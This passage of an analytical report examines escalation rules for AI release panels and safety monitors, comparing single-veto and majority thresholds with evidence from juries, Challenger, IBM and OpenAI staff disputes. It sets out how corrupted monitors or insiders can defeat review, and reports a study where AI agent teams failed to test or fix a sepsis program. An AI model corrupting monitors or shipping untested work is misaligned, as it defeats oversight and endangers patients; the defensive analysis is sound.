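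If reviewers with one monitor recognise 95% of the dangerous sessions they see, they stop about 13 a day. The five monitors send them nearly all 20, but if reviewers recognise fewer than two thirds of these, they stop fewer than they did with one monitor. A company can measure how many its reviewers recognise by mixing known dangerous sessions into the queue and counting how many they catch. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, with artificial images of weapons.

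### Few releases, many sessions

For a release panel, false alarms mainly cause delay. A company that reviewed 20 models a year with the panel of five would escalate about eight of them under a single-veto rule and two if it required two flags. Eight two-week reviews would keep one specialist team busy for less than a third of the year, and a newly escalated model would wait about a week on average.

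If a full review costs $100,000 in staff time and a two-week delay loses another $20 million in sales, each false alarm costs about 200 times as much as the staff time alone. The single-veto rule then has the lowest total cost only when a miss costs more than about $11 billion, compared with $57 million without the delay. That threshold is still below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm, so the rule remains defensible for the worst dangers but not for ordinary product faults. Companies can shorten the delay by starting the full review while other work on the model continues.

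Breast screening is the most useful comparison for release decisions because trained people examine the same evidence separately and then discuss it. Its results support letting one reader call for a discussion, as long as the readers work independently, but not letting one reader order a recall, because the German consensus meeting cleared most of the cases that only the AI had flagged.

For monitors, the scarcest resource is reviewers' time and attention, and the hospital studies are more relevant. Like monitors, the nurses repeatedly measured many subjects, most of whom were safe, and adding one more trigger produced many extra calls but identified few extra patients. A single flag can still be enough to start a second automated check. Before using one flag to send a case to a human reviewer, a company should count how many extra cases reviewers would have to read for each additional danger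 they found.

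## How does the power to object alone affect reviewers?

The power to object alone lets a lone doubter trigger a second look without winning a vote, but it also makes that person visibly responsible for the delay. Experiments and accidents suggest that people with this power often don't use it, especially when they expect blame or assume a colleague will speak up.

Reviewers can quickly build up grounds for blame under a single-veto rule. If the panel of five reviewed 1,000 models, it would produce about 322 lone objections, or 64 per reviewer, and 567 out of every 568 would concern a safe model. Each reviewer would have about a one in nine chance of making even one lone objection to an unsafe model. A manager who rated reviewers by how often the specialists confirmed their doubts would rate them all as failures. Yet if missing an unsafe model is as bad as conducting 1,000 full reviews, every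 one of those objections was worth making. Reviewers don't build up such a record under a majority rule, because a model gets a full review only if at least three of them object.

### Why a rational reviewer might suppress a doubt

Some reviewers may hold back even if nobody would blame them. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) for juries that can convict only unanimously. Restated for a panel on which one flag blocks a release, their argument has four steps:

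1. A flag changes the outcome only if the other four reviewers all sign off. If anyone else flags the model, the panel blocks it anyway.
2. A reviewer with a doubt should therefore ask how likely danger is when four colleagues have signed off.
3. If those colleagues report honestly, their signoffs are evidence that the model is safe.
4. If that evidence outweighs the doubt, the reviewer should sign off too.

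On the panel of five, a reviewer's own doubt raises the chance of danger from 1 in 50 to 1 in 8, but four honest signoffs then lower it to 1 in 568. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 1 in 101, so the reviewer should not object.

The other four can reason the same way, however. If they all sign off whatever they think, their signoffs mean nothing, the chance of danger is back to 1 in 8, and the reviewer should speak up after all. The stable outcome lies in between. Each reviewer who has a doubt flags it with a probability s that makes flagging and staying silent equally good:

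1/7 × [(1 − 0.7s) / (1 − 0.1s)]⁴ = 1/100

The left side is the odds of danger given one doubt and four signoffs. The solution is s ≈ 0.75, so reviewers suppress a quarter of their doubts. The panel then lets through 2.4% of dangerous models, ten times as many as it would if everyone were honest.

Adding reviewers makes this worse. On a panel of 15, each reviewer would flag only 28% of doubts, and the panel would miss 3.8% of dangerous models. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above zero however large a unanimous jury becomes, while under majority rule it shrinks towards zero. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a theoretical result by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that the same predictions hold when people vote in turn.

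### Discussion before the vote

Real reviewers talk to each other, unlike the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a straw poll before the binding vote. If the members want roughly the same thing, each has a reason to answer the poll honestly, since everyone then knows how many doubts there are and agrees on what to do about them. In the example, one doubt in the poll would lead all five to approve the release, and two doubts, which mean a 1 in 28 chance of danger, would lead them all to block it. The panel would in effect follow a two-flag rule, which is the best rule for those stakes.

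Gerardi and Yariv's *Deliberative Voting* (2007) shows that once members can talk freely before they vote, every threshold except the two unanimous ones allows the same set of possible outcomes. Members can settle the matter in discussion and then all vote the same way, so no single changed vote affects the result. On a panel of five, this makes thresholds of two, three and four equivalent. The single-veto rule differs because one reviewer can still overturn the group's agreement.

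Honest discussion is harder to sustain if the members want different things. A reviewer who is keener than the others to release the model has a reason to hide doubts in both the straw poll and the vote. Feddersen later became sceptical, saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen, 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three or six people. Each person privately drew a ball from a jar in which 70% of the balls were one colour. The group then voted on which of two jars it was, with one answer standing for conviction. When conviction required a unanimous vote and members could not confer, the theory predicted that people whose ball suggested innocence would still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups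 of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were about 36% and 48%.

People do therefore strategically suppress what they have seen, but in the larger groups they did it less than the theory predicts. The theory implies that a unanimous group of six would convict 19% of innocent defendants, while a rate of 48% implies 7% at most. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. One person who votes to acquit, whether honestly or by mistake, is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction. Similarly, one stubborn reviewer can make up for several strategic ones under a single-veto rule. The subjects had no managers or deadlines, though, so the experiment tests only the strategic reason for silence.

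### When a flag only triggers a review

The strategic argument is much weaker if a flag escalates a release instead of blocking it. Suppose, as before, that wrongly blocking a safe model is as bad as having to do 20 full reviews. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, it is as bad as having to do 2,000. A lone doubt justifies a full review once a miss is as bad as 568 reviews, or about 1,200 if the review is imperfect. The reviewer should therefore raise the doubt, even though they should have kept quiet when a flag blocked the release.

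Coughlan makes a similar point about juries. In a real trial, a lone holdout usually causes a mistrial, which may lead to a second trial, much like a full review. The possibility of a second trial can make honest voting rational under a unanimity rule.

Reviewers again have an incentive to stay silent if the stakes are too low for a single-veto rule. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a full review, they should again suppress about a quarter of their doubts. A company that notices reviewers holding back might therefore do better to require two flags than to urge them to be braver.

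Written reasons also help because they convey more than the bare yes or no that the strategic argument assumes. Four signoffs may reasonably outweigh an objection like "I have a bad feeling about the biology results." But if a reviewer writes that the testers stopped after two hours, the other four may not have known this when they signed off, so their signoffs are no evidence against it.

### Conformity and the value of one ally

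People also go along with a group when they have nothing to gain by it. In experiments that Solomon Asch reported in the 1950s, a student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others in the group were actors, who gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. The students went along with them about 37% of the time, although people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

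When one of the actors gave the right answer, the subjects made a quarter as many errors. Their errors still fell to 9% when the dissenting actor was also wrong, choosing a line further off than the majority's. If the dissenting actor joined the majority partway through, the errors came back.

Bond and Smith's 1996 review of 133 such studies from 17 countries found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s but not disappeared. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine found that even an ally with obviously poor eyesight reduced conformity, though less than one who could see well.

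Under a single-veto rule, a doubter can change the outcome without an ally but may still need one to speak up. The simplest remedy is a private first vote, in which reviewers record their judgements before they hear anyone else's. Asch's subjects conformed much less when they could write their answers down. Groups also tend to keep to their first vote. *A Jury of One*, a study of criminal juries, notes that research consistently finds a strong link between a jury's first ballot and its verdict.

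When reviewers vote privately, they will raise some flags that a short conversation would have prevented. They can still have that conversation after the vote, as long as a flag stands until its author withdraws it in writing. Private voting protects reviewers less if the company then questions only those who objected, as Anthropic did after its staff survey.

### Leaving it to somebody else

If any panel member can object alone, each can assume that someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

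A single-veto rule needs only one person to respond. If five listeners each respond 31% of the time, independently, at least one of them responds 84% of the time, which is about as often as one person alone did.

Andreas Diekmann's "volunteer's dilemma" (1985) shows how a group can do worse than that. Suppose all n reviewers see the same danger, each would pay a personal price c for flagging it, and each would lose b if nobody did. In the stable outcome where everyone behaves alike, the chance that nobody flags it is

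(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If flagging a danger is a tenth as bad for a reviewer as the disaster would be, a reviewer with sole responsibility always flags it. In a panel of five, no one flags it 5.6% of the time, and in a panel of 15, this rises to 8.5%. The earlier result that a larger single-veto panel catches more dangers holds only if reviewers don't become less likely to flag dangers when others share the responsibility.

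AI agents can behave similarly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one project manager and eight coders.

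The gap was widest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, whose teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the model did alone. Averaged over five models, the results were:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | +24.1 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 points |
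| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 points |

Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap between a team and a lone agent. The model that classified the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its classifications, although it had to quote evidence for each one. Teams also did worse on a second task, a news recommender, but diffusion of responsibility explained much less of that gap.

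Two of the arrangements that did not reliably close the gap resemble escalation rules. In one, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the other, coders had to escalate any safety concern to the project manager, who decided what to do. Both probably fell short because an agent that never tests the whole program has no concern to escalate. The safety lead, by contrast, had a duty to check the complete system and the authority to change any part of it.

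The study covers only Anthropic's models, which were building software rather than reviewing it. Still, it suggests that a release panel should make a specific person responsible for looking for each major danger, in addition to giving everyone the right to object.

A company could rotate that job so that nobody becomes known as the person who delays releases. Rotation works best among people with similar expertise, since otherwise it could take the biology tests away from the only biosecurity specialist. A company also can't replace real doubters by assigning someone to object. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate.

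### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before against launching.

The forecast was for freezing weather, and cold makes the seals stiff and slow to close a gap. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the reasoning, with some justification, since the data showed that hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against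 it.

Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and all the pressure fell on the people who held it. The company asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

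Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said much the same, and added that they could not prove it. Marshall's managers denied applying pressure, but the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

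The evidence that night was too thin to show whether the seals would fail or hold, so the result depended on which side had to prove its case. If Marshall had needed to show that the seals were safe in the cold, it would have had to wait for warmer weather or more tests. AI companies accept the same burden of proof when they act because they "cannot rule out" a danger. Under this burden, a lone objector only has to point to a missing test, but without a limit, such objections could stop every launch. For AI releases, that limit could be the full review, after which a decision-maker weighs any remaining doubt.

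NASA now has a formal procedure for dissent. Under the 2021 version of its requirements for managing space flight programmes, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also learns of it. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal all the way to NASA's Administrator, and the agency keeps a permanent record.

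This process is a single-veto escalation rule because one person can start it, although it guarantees a decision from someone more senior, not an automatic halt. It would have taken the Thiokol engineers' doubts past the managers who wanted to launch. But written procedures have limited effect. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA engineers had again needed to prove that a situation was unsafe.

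### Safety staff at OpenAI

Most of the publicly documented disputes over safety staff at AI companies come from OpenAI. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) cites reporting that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o's safety tests despite employees' concerns before releasing the model in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

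That same year, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks after other channels have failed. Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) that about half of them signed anonymously.

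Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason he was fired and not just warned. The main official reason was that he had leaked information, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a 2024 commentary. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

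In the most recent dismissals, around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

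The researchers give a different account. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had been given the access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. They believe they stayed within their jobs when they dealt with outsiders.

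The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but it hasn't published the details that would support its case. The effect on other reviewers doesn't depend on the true reason for the firings. If colleagues can't tell what the three did wrong, they may avoid anything similar, including raising doubts and talking to outside evaluators. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues have already become afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but in November METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, with limited access.

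On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the firings and asked for answers by November 13. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the lawmakers want to know what the three researchers shared and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also want OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information.

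The letter, citing The New York Times, describes an earlier warning that bears more directly on escalation. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the two employees were willing to speak up but lacked the power to force a review. A rule that gave either of them that power might have exposed the gap in time.

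### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that someone has broken the law. A model can be dangerous without being illegal, so these laws may not cover an employee who thinks a company's tests were too weak. It is also hard to prove why an employer fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the employees who stay see this uncertainty as a warning.

California's SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, fills part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities,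 a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company, which has the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

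The act's protection is poorly suited to the early, uncertain doubts that a single-veto rule is meant to collect. The fifth reviewer, who thinks the biology testers gave up too soon, might not yet have reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger". The act also does not list conversations with outside evaluators such as METR as protected disclosures. A company that adopts a single-veto rule would therefore need its own promise not to penalise a reviewer for an honest flag, even if the full review shows it to be wrong.

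## Can the rule be manipulated?

People can manipulate any escalation rule. The single-veto rule is the easiest to abuse for delay, because one reviewer acting in bad faith on a panel of five can force a full review of a safe model. It is also the hardest to abuse for hiding a danger, because anyone who wants to prevent a full review that all five reviewers support has to silence every one of them.

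### How many reviewers a manipulator needs

If a rule requires k flags from n reviewers, someone who wants to force an escalation must control k reviewers. To block an escalation that every reviewer would support, they must silence n − k + 1 reviewers, which leaves only k − 1 flags. They might control human reviewers through bribes, threats or promises, and automated monitors by tampering with them.

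| Rule | Reviewers needed to force a full review | Reviewers to silence if all five would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Single-veto | 1 | 5 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Four-of-five | 4 | 2 |

In a panel of n reviewers, the number who must be silenced to prevent a review and the number needed to force one always add up to n + 1, so any threshold that makes the panel harder to silence also makes it easier to abuse for delay. Adding reviewers to a single-veto panel makes it harder to silence but doesn't protect against delay, because one person out of 15 can still force a review, and there are more people who might want to.

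If only one reviewer would have noticed the danger, however, silencing that person is enough to defeat the single-veto rule. A majority rule would miss the danger even without interference, because a lone flag never triggers a full review. In the earlier example of subtle dangers, which each reviewer spots 45% of the time, exactly one of the five spots the danger in 21% of cases and nobody does in 5%. An insider who could always find and silence the lone objector would raise the single-veto panel's miss rate from 5% to 26%. Finding that person may be easy if the panel has only one biosecurity specialist.

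Averaging scores can be easier to manipulate than any of these voting rules. Suppose five monitors score a case from −10 to +10, and the system escalates it if the average is above zero. If four monitors give +2 and a corrupted one gives −10, the average is −0.4 and the system doesn't escalate the case. With the signs reversed, the corrupted monitor could force an escalation that the other four oppose. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves that if scores are unbounded, one biased judge can shift a panel's average by any amount, however many judges there are.

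They recommend a kind of median instead, which resists manipulation until half the panel is corrupt. With five monitors that each give a single score, escalating when the median is above zero is the same as majority voting, so a manipulator would have to corrupt three. The median does worse than the average when the only errors are random. Averaging did well in the earlier comparison of safety monitors, but nobody was trying to manipulate them.

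### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who design networks of machines distinguish safety from liveness. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe safety as a guarantee that some "bad thing" never happens, and liveness as a guarantee that some "good thing" eventually does. For an escalation rule, safety means that no dangerous case gets through, and liveness means that safe cases do.

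As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a company could avoid releasing a dangerous model by never releasing any model.

The two kinds of failure also differ in whether anyone can undo them. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, a safety failure happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired, whereas a good thing that hasn't happened yet still might. A company can't take back the published weights of a dangerous model, but it can release a wrongly delayed model next month. But in practice a delay can last so long that it amounts to a refusal. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software design, gives the example of a brunch invitation that arrives ten days late and suggests counting such delays as liveness failures too.

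Safety fails when too many reviewers sign off on a dangerous case, and liveness fails when too many flag a safe one or don't answer. A manager with a launch date wants signoffs, while a rival team that needs the same computing power may want flags. Measures against one kind of manipulation may do nothing about the other.

Suppose a manipulator controls f of the n reviewers, the others always judge correctly, and k flags block a case outright. The rule guarantees that every unsafe case is blocked (safety) and every safe case goes through (liveness) only when k is at least f + 1 and at most n − f. With five reviewers, thresholds of two, three and four all work if one is corrupt, but only three, a simple majority, works if two are. A single veto (k = 1) fails with even one corrupt reviewer, who can block every safe case.

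That is a strong argument against letting one person block a release, but a weaker one against letting one person escalate it, provided the full review finishes and reaches the right answer. Assuming that honest reviewers never err also makes the majority rule look better than it is, since on the illustrative panel that rule misses 16% of dangerous models even when nobody interferes.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that approve payments. Under attack, requiring every monitor to approve blocked 98.5% of correct payments, while requiring approval from two independent sources of evidence blocked 0.4%. The first rule is a single veto with no full review behind it. The result may not apply well to model releases, because a company can check a payment's details against several independent records but may have only one set of biology tests for a model.

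### The liberum veto

Outsiders came to exploit the single-deputy veto in the Polish–Lithuanian parliament. In the early 17th century, a veto struck down only the law in question, and other deputies often persuaded or intimidated the objector into backing down. By 1688, one objection could end a whole session, and that year's session broke up before its proceedings had begun.

Russia and Prussia wanted to keep Poland-Lithuania weak, so they bribed deputies in its parliament to veto reforms. They needed only one deputy each time, whereas under majority rule they would have had to bribe more than half of those voting. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. In the roughly 30 years around the reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

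Deputies eventually worked around the veto by meeting as a "confederated" parliament, where it did not apply. One such parliament abolished the veto in 1791. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč, however, credits the veto with restraining kings and helping to protect religious tolerance.

If a full review has no deadline, a reviewer who triggers one has much the same power as a deputy in the old Polish parliament, who could block legislation alone under the liberum veto. The reviewer's colleagues then have the same reason as the other deputies did to look for a way around the rule.

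### One-person escalation at IBM

For decades, IBM ran something much closer to a single-veto escalation rule. Duby, a former science and technology director of IBM Europe, describes it from experience in *The Rise and Fall of IBM* (1995). Any one employee could register a disagreement with a plan and grade its seriousness. The mildest grade was a "concern", the next a "deadlock", and the most serious, the "nonconcur", went to the top of the company for a decision. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to a higher level.

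Managers learned to trade objections, agreeing not to oppose a colleague's product launch in return for support for another project. Objections can be traded this way whenever one person's flag can cause a damaging delay. If the biology reviewer on a release panel also wanted more computing power for research, they might get it by hinting that they would withhold their signoff. Under a majority rule, the same reviewer would need two allies to make the threat credible.

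Other IBM managers used the top grade so often that colleagues stopped worrying about it. This is the alarm fatigue described earlier, caused here by a few people who objected out of habit.

In *Who says elephants can't dance?*, Gerstner (2002) recalls that when he took over IBM in the 1990s, a "spider's web of checks, approvals, and validation" made decisions extremely slow. At the time, IBM announced new mainframes every four or five years. By the time he wrote the book, it launched them every 18 months on average. eWeek notes that he writes scornfully about the nonconcur procedure, which he abolished.

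The faster launches don't show how much harm the objections had done, since Gerstner changed much else and the technology changed too. Duby calls the system remarkable and says it worked very well for a long time, during which IBM grew by 10–15% a year. The system also differed from a safety panel because IBM deliberately gave its departments conflicting goals, so they often objected to protect their own interests rather than the company's. An AI company would recreate this problem if it chose its safety reviewers to represent competing product teams.

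### Getting a dangerous case past the reviewers

Someone who wants a release to go ahead can start by choosing the reviewers. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM until 1971, told the Wall Street Journal that when he was dissatisfied with a management committee, he would disband it and form another a month later under a different name to "get the group I wanted" (Smith 1986, *IBM*).

A single-veto rule is fairly resistant to filling the panel with reviewers who never object. On the illustrative panel, replacing two of the five reviewers with such people raises the miss rate from 0.24% to 2.7%. Under a majority rule, the same change raises it from 16% to 66%, because all three remaining reviewers would have to flag the model.

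No threshold helps if the case never reaches the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said chief executive Sam Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. According to AI Directory, she checked with the company's general counsel and sent the model to the board anyway.

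Murati testified under oath, but this is one person's account in a bitter case. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes OpenAI's argument that Musk is mainly trying to undermine a competitor. If the account is right, Murati's decision to check a claimed exemption with the people who had supposedly granted it was the safeguard that worked. A company could require that check every time by having its lawyers send any exemption directly to the reviewers.

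An insider can also show the panel the case but withhold the worrying evidence. If all five reviewers receive the same favourable summary, they may all sign off with sincere confidence instead of escalating, without anyone having pressured them.

People can also manipulate the rule more subtly by changing what counts as a doubt, since reclassifying the last remaining flag cancels the full review. At IBM, only the highest grade of objection guaranteed a decision from top management. Employees risked their careers if they used it wrongly, which gave them a reason to call a serious objection a "concern". Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey shows how much depends on who interprets the answers, although there is no evidence that the company meant to manipulate the result.

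An insider can still let a case lapse once it is in full review. Nobody assigns a specialist, the reviewer who objected moves to another team, and the release goes ahead under a temporary arrangement that becomes permanent. IBM guarded against this by tracking every dispute in a database. A concern that lasted more than two months automatically moved up a grade, and a problem that was not shrinking after three months called for "management attention".

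Sending too many models to full review has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a company that reviews 20 models a year, one reviewer who flagged them all would keep the specialists busy 77% of the time and raise the average wait from about a week to nearly seven weeks. The longer wait could suit a reviewer who wants to delay everything. It would also lead managers to press the specialists to work faster, which could suit an executive who wants one particular model to get only a quick look.

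### When the most pessimistic reviewer decides

One extreme opinion can decide the outcome even if everyone is honest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can act alone and all want what is best for everyone. If each member acts on a private estimate of the benefits, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for all. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. One landowner who expected "little harm", Thomas Austin, released a couple of dozen in 1859, and they became the country's most hated pest.

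In their model, each of N people estimates an action's true value V with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that somebody acts is

P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose an action is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five would do so 58% of the time. Unlike the majority opinion in Condorcet's jury theorem, the highest estimate gets worse as a group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is badly wrong.

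Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises, with the sign reversed, when any member can stop an action. The most pessimistic member then decides. Applying their model to a panel of five whose members can block a release outright gives:

| Rule | Harmful release (value −1) goes ahead | Beneficial release (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 57.8% | 99.99% |
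| Majority decides | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 42.2% |

If harmful and beneficial releases are equally common and equally important, the majority rule is clearly the best of the three. The single veto is better than the majority rule when wrongly releasing a harmful model is more than about 18 times as bad as wrongly blocking a beneficial one. A company could easily believe this about a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but not about one that might do only minor harm, such as giving poor restaurant advice.

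Letting the most pessimistic reviewer decide is also the lesser error when the harm is irreversible and the delay is short. Under an escalation rule, that reviewer decides only whether a release goes to full review. The 58% of beneficial releases that a blocking veto would stop would get that review instead, and competent specialists would approve most of them.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence, allow for the chance that theirs is the most extreme estimate in the group, or defer to a majority vote. Their slogan for the last option is "comply in action, defy in thought". They acknowledge the objection that many people now admire Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably disagreed with it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*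 goes further and argues that acting alone has usually done good.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and strong pressure to conform may once have kept unilateral action too rare. Neither side has a representative sample of cases. An escalation rule avoids part of the dispute, because a dissenter can make others examine the evidence without imposing a final decision.

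A single-veto rule within each company can't prevent the unilateralist's curse between companies. If five companies could each release a similar dangerous model, the most optimistic one might release its model even if the panels at the other four had all escalated theirs.

### Defences and their price

Requiring a written reason makes it harder to use a flag as a bare threat and gives the specialists something to test. But a skilled manipulator can write a plausible reason. When the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it said the resolution would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues note that such vetoes may reflect either national interest or an honest disagreement about the common good. Demanding detailed reasons also discourages people from raising early, vague doubts, which are sometimes right. A company could accept a one-sentence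 reason to open the review and ask for more detail during it.

A time limit stops a review from becoming a permanent block, but it encourages stalling by whoever benefits when time runs out. Supporters of a release can withhold evidence until the deadline if the model then goes ahead by default, and the objector can stall if the release stays blocked. IBM's system avoided both problems by sending overdue disputes to the next level of management. This takes senior managers' time and works only if the more senior person isn't the one who wanted to suppress the objection.

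Penalties for repeated unfounded flags deter people who object out of habit or for leverage. But a company may treat every flag as unfounded if the full review clears the model. It would then penalise nearly every lone objection, which would end honest flagging, especially where staff already fear retaliation.

A fairer test is how often a reviewer objects. An honest reviewer who flags 10% of safe models has about a 1 in 400 chance of flagging seven or more out of 20 safe models. A company could ask a reviewer who flagged that many to explain the pattern, without ruling on any single flag. It should still consider that the models may have become more dangerous and that this reviewer may have been the first to notice.

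Appointing reviewers independently makes it harder to choose agreeable ones or remove difficult ones. In September 2024, OpenAI took Altman off its Safety and Security Committee and made it an independent committee of the board. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to delay launches until safety concerns were addressed. But independent reviewers may know less about the models than employees and have less time to review them. They can also depend on the people they oversee for evidence. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced, for example, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations.

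The most useful defence against delay is to use different rules for opening and closing a review. One flag would open the review, and a majority of a separate specialist team would close it. A lone obstructer could then cause one review per model but could not prolong it. The company would also have to refuse to reopen a closed review over the same objection without new evidence, which risks shutting out an objector who was right the first time.

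This defence gives people who want to hide a danger a new target. With five reviewers and three specialists, an insider can get the model cleared by winning over two specialists instead of silencing all five reviewers. Requiring all three specialists to agree would raise that number to three, but let any one of them block the release indefinitely. A company that uses a majority to close reviews therefore needs to protect the specialists' appointments and access to evidence at least as carefully as the reviewers'.
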